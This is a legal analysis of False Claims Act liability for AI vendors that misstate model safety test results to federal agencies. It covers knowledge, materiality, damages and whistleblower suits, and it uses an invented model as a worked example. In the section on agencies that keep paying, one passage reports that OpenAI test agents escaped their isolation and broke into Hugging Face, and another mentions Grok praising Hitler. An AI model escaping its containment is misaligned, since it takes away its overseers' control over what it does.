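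The ruling may also help some defendants. WilmerHale (2023) points to the Court's description of a reckless defendant as one who is "conscious" of the risk. On that reading, a small reseller that knows little about language models and never wonders whether a safety score is right may be careless but not reckless. The Court left open whether ignoring a risk so obvious that anyone should have seen it also counts as reckless. It gave lower courts no guidance on how to decide the factual question of whether a defendant recklessly disregarded a risk, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Again Tightens FCA Intent, But Tricky Questions Linger*.

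### Researchers, signers and sales staff

A large developer may have hundreds of people who know something about a model's tests, and they often disagree. In the invented example of Alder 4, the vendor certified that the model gave prohibited help in 46 of 2,000 attempts, or 2.3 per cent. Suppose the correct count under the attached rules was 180, or 9 per cent, and a researcher had noticed that one scorer was treating partial answers as refusals. Whether the vendor had scienter would then depend largely on what its head of security did before she signed the certification.

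| What the head of security did before signing | Probable state of mind |
|---|---|
| Made the usual checks and never heard of the researcher's doubts | Honest mistake |
| Heard the doubts, had a sample scored again and sincerely concluded that the first scores were right | Honest mistake |
| Thought the researcher was probably right but signed because the bid was due | Reckless disregard |
| Suspected an error and told the researcher to stop checking until the agency had signed | Deliberate ignorance |
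| Saw the corrected count and reported the old one | Actual knowledge |

A dissenting memo is useful evidence, but it carries more weight when it reports a checkable fact than when it expresses an opinion. "I think we are underestimating the risk" shows that one employee disagreed with a judgment. If the memo instead reads "We never ran the test in paragraph 3," the signer could check that in an afternoon, and she would find it hard to explain why she didn't. Fina and Suzor expect relators to rely on such internal communications, and they expect disputes over trade secrets and private data to complicate the analysis of what a defendant knew.

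Whether the vendor knew is less clear when its researchers know the truth and its sales staff write the bid. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about undisclosed conflicts of interest, the trial judge let the jury combine what different employees knew, so the company could "know" that its statements were false even if no single employee did. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the verdict but said a plaintiff can show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard by proving that the company's structure kept it from learning the facts.

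If a salesperson copies an old refusal rate into a bid while a researcher at the same company has a newer one, the developer is therefore not automatically liable. Its position would be much worse if a contracts manager had already complained that bids often contained outdated safety figures and an executive had done nothing. The executive would not need to know which figure was wrong. Being aware of a substantial risk and deciding not to check would probably be enough to prove knowledge.

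When the researcher found the scoring error also matters. Finding it in March does not show that the vendor lied in a January bid, but it is relevant to whether the vendor knew the April invoice was false, if that invoice depends on the same figure.

### When a reseller sends the bill

When an agency buys a model through a reseller, how much it can learn about the model depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate, as Vought acknowledges in M-26-04. A developer that misleads the reseller can be liable for causing a false claim, even if the reseller believed everything it told the agency.

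The theory is much older than AI. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a subcontractor shipped falsely marked electron tubes to a company that put them into radio kits for the Army, and the Supreme Court treated the subcontractor as having caused that company's false claims. Later, the government sued Honeywell over a material it supplied for bulletproof vests that another company made. According to the Justice Department's *United States' Statement of Interest in Connection with Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion* (2021), a judge refused to end the case before trial because the parties disputed whether the data Honeywell had given the vest maker were true. A model developer that gives an integrator false test results is in much the same position.

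Courts often ask whether the false claim was a foreseeable result of what the supplier did. A developer that fills in the safety questionnaire for an integrator's bid to the Army would struggle to deny that it expected the Army to read the answers. In a fraudulent inducement case, the plaintiff must also show that the government would not have made the deal, or would have made it on different terms, if it had known the truth. The Justice Department says this is not a "heavy burden". It may be heavier when a model is a small part of a large purchase. If an agency chose an integrator for its experience with payroll systems and would have accepted any competent chatbot, the developer's false statement about its model's refusal rate probably did not cause the sale.

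Resellers can also make a true statement false. Suppose a developer accurately reports that its filters blocked 97 per cent of a set of requests for malware. The reseller switches off the filters because they slow the product down, but gives the agency the same figure. The reseller has made the false statement, and the developer has a good defence as long as it did not know. That defence would be much weaker if the developer's support engineers helped to remove the filters and its sales staff then supplied the old figure for the next federal bid. M-26-04 suggests that agencies consider asking resellers to disclose such changes, so an agency can get a written answer about them before it buys.

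Some developers will also owe duties through their subcontracts. The Energy Department's acquisition letter of May 2026, which applies M-26-04 to the department, contains a clause on unbiased AI that contractors must pass to subcontractors "at all tiers". A developer three contracts away from the department could therefore have signed the clause.

### The test for materiality

In *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the case about unlicensed counselling staff, the Supreme Court called the materiality standard "demanding". It told courts to look at the likely or actual behaviour of the recipient of the false statement. A statement is not material just because the government could have refused to pay if it had known the truth.

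In the opinion's first example, a company that sells the government guns knows they must shoot, even if the contract does not say so. In the second, the government buys health services and requires contractors to use American-made staplers. The government's lawyers had argued that a clinic with foreign staplers would violate the Act whenever it billed without disclosing them. The Court called that view of liability "extraordinarily expansive" and rejected it.

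The Justice Department finds four factors in the opinion, none of which decides a case alone:

- **The label.** A contract may call a requirement a condition of payment. That is relevant, but it does not make a breach material.
- **The essence of the bargain.** The Court cites an old New York case about a land seller who mentioned two planned streets near the property and left out a third that might cut through it. No one could reasonably say that the buyer would have signed anyway.
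- **The size of the breach.** Minor or insubstantial failures are not material.
- **The government's conduct.** If the government consistently refuses to pay when contractors break a requirement, and the defendant knows this, the requirement is probably material. If it pays a claim in full despite actual knowledge of the breach, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not. Regular payment of similar claims is also strong evidence against materiality, unless the government has signalled that it is changing its position.

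The last factor seemed likely to defeat the *Escobar* relators, but the First Circuit held that they had adequately alleged materiality, according to Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016). Massachusetts had investigated the counselling centre and settled for a nominal fine and better training, without cancelling the contract or seeking its money back. SCOTUSblog had written that the contractor might well win when the case returned to the lower court. The First Circuit, however, distinguished awareness of allegations from knowledge that they are true, and regulators who had received complaints about the centre did not learn the full extent of the violations until well after the suit began.

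### The Aerojet Rocketdyne case

Aerojet Rocketdyne makes engines for rockets and missiles, mostly for the Defense Department and NASA. Brian Markus became its senior director for cybersecurity in June 2014. Since November 2013, Defense Department rules had required contractors to protect sensitive technical data with specified security controls or explain what they were doing instead. NASA's rules allowed no alternatives.

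In 2014 an outside firm, Emagined Security, checked Aerojet against 59 of the Pentagon's controls and found five fully in place, 35 partly in place and 19 missing. The Justice Department contrasts this with a letter to the Air Force that year, in which Aerojet said it complied with "the majority of the clause's requirements". *United States of America ex rel. Brian Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2022) reports that the company also sent several agencies a table marking ten controls as "in place and compliant", although its internal emails put the number at five. One auditing firm got into the company's network within four hours.

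Markus alleged that he refused in July 2015 to sign documents saying that the company now complied, and that he called its ethics hotline. Aerojet dismissed him that September, and he filed his suit in October. The Justice Department declined to take it over in June 2018, so he pursued it alone.

Aerojet's main defence was that it had told its customers. It had sent letters and tables that admitted gaps, and it had discussed them in meetings and calls. Officials had acknowledged the problem, and some were working with the company on a waiver. On that basis and three others, Aerojet asked the court to dismiss the fraud claims for lack of materiality. Judge William Shubb rejected all four arguments in *United States of America ex rel. Brian Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings* (2019):

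- Aerojet said it had disclosed its non-compliance. Shubb answered that a partial disclosure does not remove liability, and Markus alleged that the company had picked which data to report.
- Aerojet pointed out that agencies had kept giving it contracts after the suit began and that the Justice Department had not intervened. The judge thought the later contracts might rest on different facts, and he noted that the department can have many reasons for declining a case.
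- Aerojet argued that the agencies were buying rocket engines and missile defence, not cybersecurity. But without the controls, the company might not have been able to handle the technical data it needed for the work.
- Aerojet said the Pentagon knew that the whole defence industry was falling short. Shubb replied that the Pentagon could still care how far short a particular company fell.

One of Aerojet's exhibits weakened its argument. In it, a Pentagon official said the department could not waive the rules, even for an urgent contract, but thought the company could become compliant fairly easily. The official based that opinion on Aerojet's letter, which, according to Markus, left out important failures.

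The Justice Department still had an interest in how the court read the law and filed its statement in October 2021. It argued that an agency may have good reasons to keep paying a contractor that has broken the rules. Troops in a war zone need supplies, and Medicaid patients need their local pharmacy. Hundreds of relators accuse contractors every year, and agencies cannot cancel a contract each time. The department even argued that an agency's patience may show that a requirement is important, because the agency is trying to get the contractor to meet it.

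In February 2022 Judge Shubb refused to decide the main claim, inducement, without a trial. Aerojet had not explained why its audit showed five compliant controls but its table showed ten. Nobody had a record of what Aerojet had said in the meetings and calls. A jury could find that the agencies had incomplete information, and that they might have refused the contracts or paid less if they had known more. The inducement claim went forward on seven contracts. Shubb dismissed a separate claim of false certification because it relied only on an invoice under a contract that NASA had awarded after Markus sued.

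The trial began on April 26, 2022. Hinckley Allen's *The Future of DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative After Aerojet* reports that Aerojet settled the next day, before any witness had testified. Markus had sought at least $2.6 billion, according to the National Law Review's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Trial and Settlement*. The Department of Justice announced that the company agreed to pay $9 million, with no finding of liability, and that Markus received $2.61 million of that amount.

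The rulings are a warning to AI vendors about incomplete disclosure, but they do not prove that such suits succeed. Shubb decided only that a jury could have found for Markus, and other judges do not have to follow him. Still, the case reached trial even though the government had declined to take it over, the customers knew about some of the problems, and the engines worked.

### How much the "material" label is worth

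Under *Escobar*, the "material" label that M-26-04 recommends for AI contracts is relevant but not decisive, and relators who relied mainly on labels have lost. In a case against Raytheon, a federal court in California found that mandatory compliance with the contract provisions was not enough to establish materiality. A court in Washington rejected a complaint against Comstor that rested largely on an express condition of payment, and noted that the agency was willing to "work with" vendors on compliance.

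The administration used stronger wording in Executive Order 14398, a 2026 order on diversity programmes, which requires contractors to agree that compliance with its clause is material to payment for purposes of the False Claims Act. Fox Rothschild (2026) thinks this wording is unlikely to work, given *Escobar*. The AI label should be weaker still, because M-26-04 ties it to ending the contracts of vendors that refuse to correct violations, not to the Act. A defendant could argue that an agency following the memorandum would have asked for a correction first and kept paying in the meantime.

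The label may be more useful as evidence of scienter, because a vendor that signed a contract calling a requirement material will have difficulty claiming it didn't know the agency cared. The gun example in *Escobar* suggests that some requirements are too obvious to need a label, but few people would consider a neutrality score one of them.

An agency's procedures are better evidence of materiality than a label. The Energy Department's letter repeats the label but also requires testing for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness before an AI system is used. For high-impact systems, the chief AI officer must agree in writing and cybersecurity staff must approve before the department awards the contract. If a vendor invented a security test and staff relied on it to approve the purchase, the plaintiff could show materiality without any label, because the department could not have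 awarded the contract without that approval. The letter does not yet apply to the large contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

A requirement may also be immaterial if the agency ignores it. In *United States ex rel. Kelly v. Serco* (2017), a contractor had sent the Department of Homeland Security progress reports in the wrong format. The Ninth Circuit found that this was not material, because the department considered the reports unhelpful and did not use them. If an agency requests a system card but files it without reading it, a court could likewise find that defects in the card were not material.

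The table applies these factors to four false statements by an AI vendor.

| False statement | Does the M-26-04 label cover it? | How close is it to what the agency bought? | Agency conduct that would help a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented score on a test of political neutrality | Yes, if the contract requires the score and uses the label | Close for a chatbot that answers the public, distant for a tool that summarizes security alerts | It rejected other vendors over their scores |
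| A certificate that the vendor deleted agency data it still holds | No | Close if the data are sensitive | It ended an earlier contract over poor data handling |
| An invented test of whether the model helps with biological weapons | Doubtful | Close for a biology laboratory's research assistant, distant for a tool that drafts travel letters | It gave the vendor credit for the test when choosing a winner |
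| A report that an update left the safeguards unchanged when it weakened them | Doubtful, unless the change affects neutrality or truthfulness | Close for an agent that can send email or alter records | It suspended another model after a similar change |

The third column depends on the agency's use of the model, so the same lie about the same model could be material in one contract and not in another. Even the White House memorandum notes that neutrality will probably matter less than truthfulness in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

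### When agencies keep paying

AI vendors have a stronger version of Aerojet's argument that everyone knew about the problem. Agencies buy language models knowing that the models sometimes invent facts and that determined users can get round the safeguards. Fina and Suzor expect courts to struggle with materiality because the government may knowingly accept the risk of a flaw. A vendor that merely failed to mention that its model can make mistakes would be hard to sue.

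An agency can accept a general risk without knowing that a particular statement is false. It may accept that Alder 4 will sometimes help an attacker and still choose it over a competitor because the vendor reported a rate of 2.3 per cent. Shubb made a similar distinction when he held that the extent of Aerojet's non-compliance could matter even if the Pentagon never expected full compliance.

Agencies' reactions to public failures can be hard to interpret. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. In August, *Wired* reported that the GSA had been about to offer Grok to federal agencies but dropped the plan after the posts. Yet within a week of the posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and in September the GSA agreed to offer Grok for 42 cents per agency. A plaintiff in a case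 about offensive output could cite the GSA's first decision as evidence that such failures affect purchases, while the defendant would cite the Defense Department's contract and the GSA's later agreement. A court would need to know what xAI told the agencies between the posts and these deals, because a convincing account of the repairs could explain why the GSA changed its mind.

The same analysis would apply to OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in. An agency that renewed a contract with OpenAI after reading METR's published findings would have trouble arguing that it would never have bought from a developer whose test agents had escaped their isolation. The renewal would be much weaker evidence of how the agency viewed a false statement the findings did not expose, such as a certificate about the isolation of the agency's own system. It would also be weaker evidence about earlier payments, which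 the agency made without that information.

The Justice Department's argument about essential supplies is weaker for a chatbot than for a rocket engine that the Army can get from only one source. An agency can often get a similar chatbot from another developer, and the GSA AI clause lets it suspend the model at any time. If the agency learns of a serious breach, has an alternative and still pays in full for another year, a court may well conclude that the breach did not matter much to it. The agency has a better excuse for continuing to pay if it has built a benefits system around the model and needs months to switch.

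An agency that wants to keep using a flawed product can protect a later case by recording its objection. It could write to the vendor that the safeguards do not meet the contract, set a deadline for repairs, withhold part of the payment and note why it cannot switch immediately. This would make it harder for the defendant to present the continued payments as evidence of indifference. Silence would help the defendant, particularly if officials had heard about the problem from several sources. The Justice Department acknowledges three cases, one of them against Honeywell, in which courts found no materiality because the government had learned of the conduct from sources beyond the relator's allegations. Rhombus Power could make a similar argument about its forecasts.

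### What a vendor gains by telling the truth

A vendor's best protection is to disclose its errors. If the vendor of Alder 4 tells the agency about the scoring error before the agency relies on the figure, the agency cannot easily claim that it was deceived. If the agency reads the vendor's correction letter and pays anyway, the payment is strong evidence that the difference between 2.3 and 9 per cent was not material. The letter also shows that the vendor was not trying to hide the error, which makes scienter harder to prove.

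But the disclosure has to be specific. The warning "Alder 4, like all language models, may sometimes produce harmful output" would be true and nearly useless, because the agency already knew it. A useful correction would look more like this:

> Our December 1 statement said that Alder 4 gave prohibited help in 46 of 2,000 attempts. The correct number is 180. One reviewer scored partial answers as refusals. We found the error on March 9 and have not yet changed the model. The incorrect figure also appears on page 14 of our bid. Please tell us whether you want to suspend use while we work on a fix.

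The agency can now compare the two figures, find every place where the vendor used the wrong one, and decide what to do. Aerojet's disclosures were allegedly not that complete. A vendor that admits to three problems but omits the worst may be worse off than it expects, because the admission can make the agency believe it knows about all the problems.

The vendor should send the contracting officer a written correction. A remark to an agency engineer on a call may never reach the people who approve payments, and years later nobody may be able to prove what the vendor said. Aerojet had this problem with its meetings. Correcting a false figure with one agency also does little to help a vendor that gave the same figure to five others.

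A late correction protects the vendor better on invoices it sends afterward than on those it has already sent. If the vendor won the contract with a figure it knew was false, admitting this after the award does not undo the lie. The agency's decision to keep the contract after learning the truth would still be evidence that the figure had not mattered, but the plaintiff could answer that cancelling a contract midway costs more than choosing a different bidder at the start.

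Disclosing a failure also does not excuse the breach. The agency can still demand a repair, refuse payment or end the contract if its terms allow, and an official who dismisses the problem may have no authority to waive the requirement. A vendor that discloses a failure and then certifies that it complies has made a new false statement. It could argue that the agency already knew of the failure, but under *Escobar* that knowledge is strong evidence against materiality, not an automatic defence.

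## How much a vendor could have to pay

A vendor that loses an FCA case owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The penalty ranges from $14,308 to $28,619, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025). The government normally raises both ends of this range every year for inflation but did not in 2026. The calculation requires the October 2025 consumer price index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce because of a government shutdown, according to Vought's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

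A court must impose the penalty even if the government lost nothing. But for a vendor that sends a few large invoices, nearly all of what it could owe depends on the government's loss, which is often hard to calculate.

### How courts measure the loss

Courts usually measure the government's loss as the difference in value between what the vendor promised and what it delivered. In *Bornstein*, the 1976 case about falsely marked electron tubes, the Supreme Court compared the market value of the tubes the Army got with the value they would have had if they had met the specification. If an agency pays for a chatbot with tested safeguards and gets one with untested safeguards, its loss by this measure is the value of the testing.

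The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of services in the Science Applications case. The trial judge had told the jury to ignore the value of the company's work when calculating damages. The appeals court held that the government must show the work was worth less than what it thought it was buying, and that it can recover the full price only if the work had no value.

Some courts have based damages on the full price where the government received no measurable benefit. In *United States ex rel. Longhi v. Lithium Power Technologies* (2009), a battery company had won federal research awards partly by misdescribing its facilities. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, let the government recover three times the full amount of the awards, although the company had done research. The programme existed to fund eligible small firms, and the court saw no tangible benefit to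 the government from funding one that had lied.

The Justice Department tried to use the same idea in a cybersecurity case against Georgia Tech. It alleged that the Pentagon had received research "of diminished or no value," as Hogan Lovells notes, but the parties settled before a court ruled.

An AI vendor that won a contract with an invented test would face both measures of damages. The agency could argue that it would never have signed had it known, and should get all its money back. The vendor could reply that the agency got value from the thousands of questions its model answered. That reply is a good one for an ordinary chatbot subscription, because the agency would otherwise have had to buy a similar product elsewhere.

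That reply is weaker for the agreements the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which covered prototypes and advice. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies promised "risk forecasting" exercises on the dangers their upcoming models might pose. If a company made up the tests behind such a forecast, the forecast would be worthless however well the software worked, and the government could claim everything it had paid for that item.

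The value of a missing safeguard has to be estimated partly by guesswork. The estimate could be based on how much less the vendor charges for the same model without filters, if it sells one, or on what the agency would have to spend to add its own. This uncertainty may not help the vendor much in settlement talks. *What We Know About DOJ's New FCA Enforcement Priorities* (Robinson, McCall and Maddoux, 2026) reports that Brenna Jenny of the Justice Department told lawyers in February 2026 that damages that are hard to quantify can still be quantified. National Law Review's *DOJ Deputy Assistant Attorney General Addresses FCA Enforcement Priorities* (2026) lists the difficulty of calculating damages among the arguments that do not persuade her department.

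The loss that a court trebles usually does not include the cost of an accident. In *United States v. Aerodex* (1972), a company sold the Navy falsely labelled bearings for aircraft engines, and the Fifth Circuit refused to count the expense of removing and replacing them. If a chatbot with missing safeguards leaked an agency's files, a court following *Aerodex* would not treble the clean-up bill. The agency could still try to recover that money in a separate claim.

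### A $40 million contract

Suppose the vendor of Alder 4 sends an agency 48 monthly invoices that total $40 million. The contract requires filters on every conversation, but the vendor has known from the start that the filters miss some of the agency's traffic. A court finds that the service was worth 20 per cent less than the agency paid.

| | Difference in value | Full price |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | $8 million | $40 million |
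| Three times the loss | $24 million | $120 million |
| 48 penalties | $686,784 to $1,373,712 | $686,784 to $1,373,712 |
| Total after a trial | $24.7 million to $25.4 million | $120.7 million to $121.4 million |
| Settlement at twice the loss | $16 million | $80 million |

The choice of damages measure changes the total by $96 million, while the judge's choice of penalty changes it by less than $700,000. Each percentage point of the price that the filters are estimated to be worth adds $1.2 million to the trebled damages, so a vendor that persuades the court that they were worth 5 per cent would owe $6 million plus penalties.

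The amount also depends on when the vendor learned of the problem. If it honestly believed until after the 24th invoice that the filters covered everything, only the last 24 invoices could be knowingly false. The loss would fall to $4 million on the first measure, and the number of penalties would fall by half.

Penalties are a much larger share of the total in health care, where a company may file a separate claim for each prescription or visit. A software company that bills once a month files far fewer claims. In March 2026 the government won a judgment of about $31 million, including about $14.7 million in penalties, against a salesman who had allegedly steered patients to a pharmacy for kickbacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

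A developer that sells through a reseller may owe even fewer penalties. Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents relators, explains that the number of penalties in *Bornstein* depended on the subcontractor's own acts, not the prime contractor's invoices. If Alder 4's developer gave an integrator one false test report and the integrator then sent the 48 invoices, the developer might owe one penalty for causing them. It might also owe penalties for any false statements it made itself.

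The damages don't shrink in the same way, because they depend on what the government lost. An integrator might bill $40 million for a benefits system and pay the developer only $2 million for the model inside it. If the developer's lie reduced the value of the whole system by 20 per cent, the trebled loss would be $24 million, or 12 times what the developer earned. But in *United States v. Honeywell International* (2022), the case about bulletproof vests, the D.C. Circuit held that a defendant gets credit for what other companies have already paid to settle claims over the same loss.

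### Why settlements are smaller

Settlement agreements usually state how much of the payment is restitution (compensation for the government's loss), partly because a company can generally deduct only that part from its taxable income. Dividing the total payment by the restitution gives the multiple of that loss the company paid.

Under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518.80, which is exactly 2.1 times the $972,628 of that sum that was restitution. *Price of Fraud*, an announcement by Air Force investigators (AFOSI), reports that Raytheon and Nightwing's $8.4 million included $4.2 million in restitution, so they paid twice the restitution amount. LOGZONE also paid twice the restitution amount, with a total of $507,144 that included $253,572 in restitution, according to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026).

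In 2023 Verizon paid $4,091,317 on restitution of $2,727,545, or only 1.5 times the loss. Crowell & Moring's *Civil Cyber-Fraud Settlement Highlights Potential for Cooperation Credit* (2023) estimates that this saved the company more than $1.3 million compared with the usual double. Verizon had reported the problem in writing, identified the individuals responsible, helped the government calculate its losses, and replaced or disciplined employees. It had also put compensating security controls in place and spent heavily on its compliance systems.

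The department has had a formal policy on such credit since 2019. The credit will most often lower the multiple and the penalties, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Announces New Guidelines for False Claims Act Settlement Credit*. Under the U.S. Code, however, a court must award at least double damages, even if the company gave investigators everything it knew within 30 days of learning of the violation and cooperated fully before any case had begun. Without those steps, the court must award triple. Verizon's multiple of 1.5 was therefore available only through a settlement, and a vendor that wants one that low has a strong reason not to go to trial.

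Settlements are also lower because the department has traditionally left out penalties to encourage companies to settle. It departed from that practice in April 2026, when a technology company paid about $17.1 million over its diversity programmes under an agreement that expressly included penalties. According to Gibson Dunn, Jenny had said in February that the department expected to seek penalties in discrimination cases. She did not announce the same for cybersecurity cases, but the department could change its practice there too.

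The two sides may also start from very different estimates of the loss. According to Hogan Lovells, MORSECORP paid $4.6 million after the relator alleged that the company had received more than $100 million from the government. Georgia Tech paid $875,000 after the government alleged that it had entered into more than $1.6 billion in contracts. These comparisons exaggerate the discount, because most of that money may have had nothing to do with the computers at issue.

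LOGZONE's case gives a better idea of what a security failing can cost when it affects all the work under a contract. The Navy paid the company $682,193 for logistics and inventory work under two contracts during the period in dispute. Restitution was 37 per cent of that sum, and the whole settlement was 74 per cent. By that standard, a 20 per cent loss for a chatbot without its promised filters would not be excessive. But LOGZONE's settlement is only one negotiated figure, and Crowell & Moring points out that Verizon's agreement did not explain how the parties calculated restitution.

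In February 2026, two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million in a case about false test results, about twice the largest cybersecurity settlement so far. According to Gibson Dunn, the government alleged that for more than a decade they had skipped required tests on road mixes and copied the data from earlier submissions. An AI vendor that copied an old model's scores into a new model's report would be doing much the same thing, although the asphalt companies allegedly did it for many years and on many roads.

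A company that settles has costs beyond the settlement itself. Honeywell Aerospace also paid $350,000 towards the relator's legal fees, and it cannot charge the cost of investigating and defending the case to its federal contracts. The government also kept its right to suspend or debar the company, which would bar it from new federal contracts.

### Contracts worth $1 and contracts worth $200 million

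Some of the best-known federal AI deals have involved almost no money. In August 2025 the GSA announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Google followed at 47 cents, and xAI at 42 cents. The companies wanted federal employees to get used to their products and could hope to charge ordinary prices later.

The two $1 offers were due to expire in August 2026, Google's price was to last through 2026, and xAI's was to last until March 2027. Anthropic's offer ran into trouble before its expiry date. The Intercept reported that in March 2026, after a dispute over military uses, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and banned its services from government use, and that a federal judge overturned the decision in August. Once an introductory offer ends, the price depends on the agency's order.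 Anyone calculating damages would have to start from the invoices, because a list price may be far from what the agency paid.

If an agency paid $1 for a worthless chatbot, the vendor would owe three times the loss, or $3, plus a penalty of between $14,308 and $28,619. If 100 agencies had each paid one $1 invoice, the trebled loss would be $300 and the penalties would total between $1.4 million and $2.9 million. But if the department settled for twice the loss and left out the penalties, as it traditionally has, the vendor would pay $200. A vendor that gives an agency a model for free submits no claim.

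The government could try to show a larger loss than $1. *Bornstein* compares market values, and a year's access for a large agency might cost $10 million commercially. If the missing safeguards cut that value by 20 per cent, the government could argue that it lost $2 million worth of service. The vendor would answer that nobody can lose $2 million on a $1 purchase. That answer is simpler and probably better, although *Bornstein* involved tubes sold at an ordinary price, so the problem did not arise there.

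A case based on later sales would be more promising. Suppose an agency accepts a vendor's false safety report along with the $1 offer, then relies on the report again when it renews a year later for $40 million. The government could then argue that the lie had induced the renewal. Damages would be calculated as in the table above, and the original price would hardly matter.

The Pentagon's agreements are at the other extreme. Each of the four companies can receive up to $200 million, but they compete for individual task orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). A company that won no orders could bill little or nothing. If a company billed the full $200 million and the government proved a 20 per cent loss, the trebled damages would be $120 million. On the full-price measure, the trebled damages would be $600 million.

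### When penalties become excessive

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and courts have applied it to FCA awards. Under the Supreme Court's general test, from *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a punishment is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offence. This limit matters most when the loss is tiny and the penalties are large, as they would be for a $1 chatbot.

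Courts have upheld awards far larger than the government's loss. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), a medical practice cost Medicare $755.54 through 214 false claims for laboratory tests. The trial court imposed the lowest penalty the law then allowed for each claim, which brought the award to about $1.18 million. The Eleventh Circuit upheld it, giving weight to the penalty range Congress had set and to the harm that fraud does to a public programme beyond the money taken.

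The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from North Dakota to Arkansas, was stricter in *Grant v. Zorn* (2024). It found a multimillion-dollar award excessive for a loss of under $100,000 and sent the case back for the award to be reduced.

The lowest penalty on a $1 invoice is $14,308, more than 14,000 times the price and a far higher ratio than in either case. A vendor would certainly argue that this is excessive. But the sum is small for a large company, and a judge might see little injustice in imposing it on one that invented a safety test. The argument would be stronger if a vendor had sent thousands of tiny invoices.

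### Whether the sums would change a developer's behaviour

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reported in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. That is about $55 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI would take in the $25 million from the worked example in less than half a day and the full-price total of $121 million in a little over two days. It would take in $600 million, the most that trebling could produce on a Pentagon agreement at its original ceiling, in about 11 days.

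The same sums are large compared with the cost of a test. The invented test of Alder 4 produced 2,000 answers for two people to score. If each person spent ten minutes on each answer, at $150 an hour, the scoring would cost $100,000. A six-week study by ten outside biologists at $200 an hour would cost $480,000. A vendor that skipped the Alder test and lied about it would save $100,000 and risk a $16 million settlement. Lying would lose money on average if the chance of having to pay were above 0.6 per cent, or above 3 per cent for the biologists' study.

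A test can cost far more if it delays a release. If a new model would bring in an extra $50 million a week, waiting three weeks for the biologists to finish the study would cost $150 million, more than any total in the worked example. However, the FCA does not require the vendor to wait. The vendor could release the model to the public on schedule and tell the agency that the study was not finished, though it might then lose the federal sale.

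The deterrent should therefore work best where the vendor has substantial federal revenue and an honest statement would cost it little. A small company that adapts an open model for two or three agencies fits that description. It may get most of its income from the government, and a settlement like LOGZONE's would take three-quarters of what it had earned from the contract. Its size would not necessarily protect it. The LOGZONE case showed that the department will act even over relatively small sums, according to Sidley Austin's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026).

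For the largest developers, losing federal customers could be a bigger threat than the damages. A debarred company cannot normally win new federal contracts, and defence contractors that build on its models might look for another supplier. The ban on Anthropic showed how quickly the government can try to cut off a vendor, though it had nothing to do with the FCA.

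## Who brings the cases: whistleblowers and the Justice Department

An agency rarely sees how a developer scored a test, so a false safety statement will often come to light only if someone inside the company reports it. Suppose the researcher who found the scoring error in Alder 4's tests gives the corrected count to the head of security. She reads it but still sends the agency a signed statement with the old figure, and the agency awards the company a $40 million contract. The researcher can bring a qui tam suit. He will need a lawyer, because courts generally do not let relators represent themselves, and he may have to keep the suit secret for years.

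### Filing the suit

Federal courts require anyone who alleges fraud to describe it in detail, which lawyers usually take to mean who did what, when, where and how. The researcher can provide most of this by quoting the sentence that reports 46 failures in 2,000 attempts, naming the person who signed it, attaching the scoring rules and explaining why the correct number was 180.

The Act punishes false claims for money, but the researcher has probably never seen an invoice. In *Clausen v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a complaint that described a billing scheme but identified no bill. The Ninth Circuit is more lenient. Under *Ebeid v. Lungwitz* (2010), a relator can describe the scheme and give reliable signs that the company billed for it. A contract with fixed monthly payments would probably count as such a sign, so the researcher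 would do better to sue in California than in Florida.

The researcher's complaint stays under seal while the Justice Department investigates, and the government routinely obtains extensions beyond the first 60 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Issues Guidance to Expedite FCA Investigations Involving Benefits Fraud*. The department told its lawyers in May 2026 to work faster, but that guidance covers benefit programmes run by the states, such as Medicaid. The researcher may still spend two or three years working beside the people he has accused, unable to tell them about the suit. If he talks, the court will not automatically dismiss his case. In *State Farm v. Rigsby* (2016), the Supreme Court let a case continue although the relators' lawyer had leaked sealed filings to journalists.

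The investigation can help the researcher a great deal, because the Justice Department can demand documents and testimony before it decides whether to join the suit. It could obtain the original answers, the scorers' messages and the stored build of Alder 4, none of which he could safely take home.

If the department intervenes, it runs the case and pays for its own lawyers and experts. Otherwise the researcher's side has to cover the costs, which can be very large. Husch Blackwell's *2026 Mid-Year FCA Update* (2026) describes a suit over support services at bases in Afghanistan, which relators took to trial without the department. The jury rejected some of their theories but awarded $15 million, which the law trebles to $45 million. The relators then asked the court to order the defendant to pay more than $96 million in fees and costs, though the court may well award less.

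### What the relator receives

A relator receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the department takes over the suit, and 25 to 30 per cent if the relator wins or settles it alone. In the Johnson Controls settlement of November 2026, the reward was $850,000 out of $5 million, or 17 per cent. Brian Markus, who pursued Aerojet Rocketdyne without the department, received 29 per cent.

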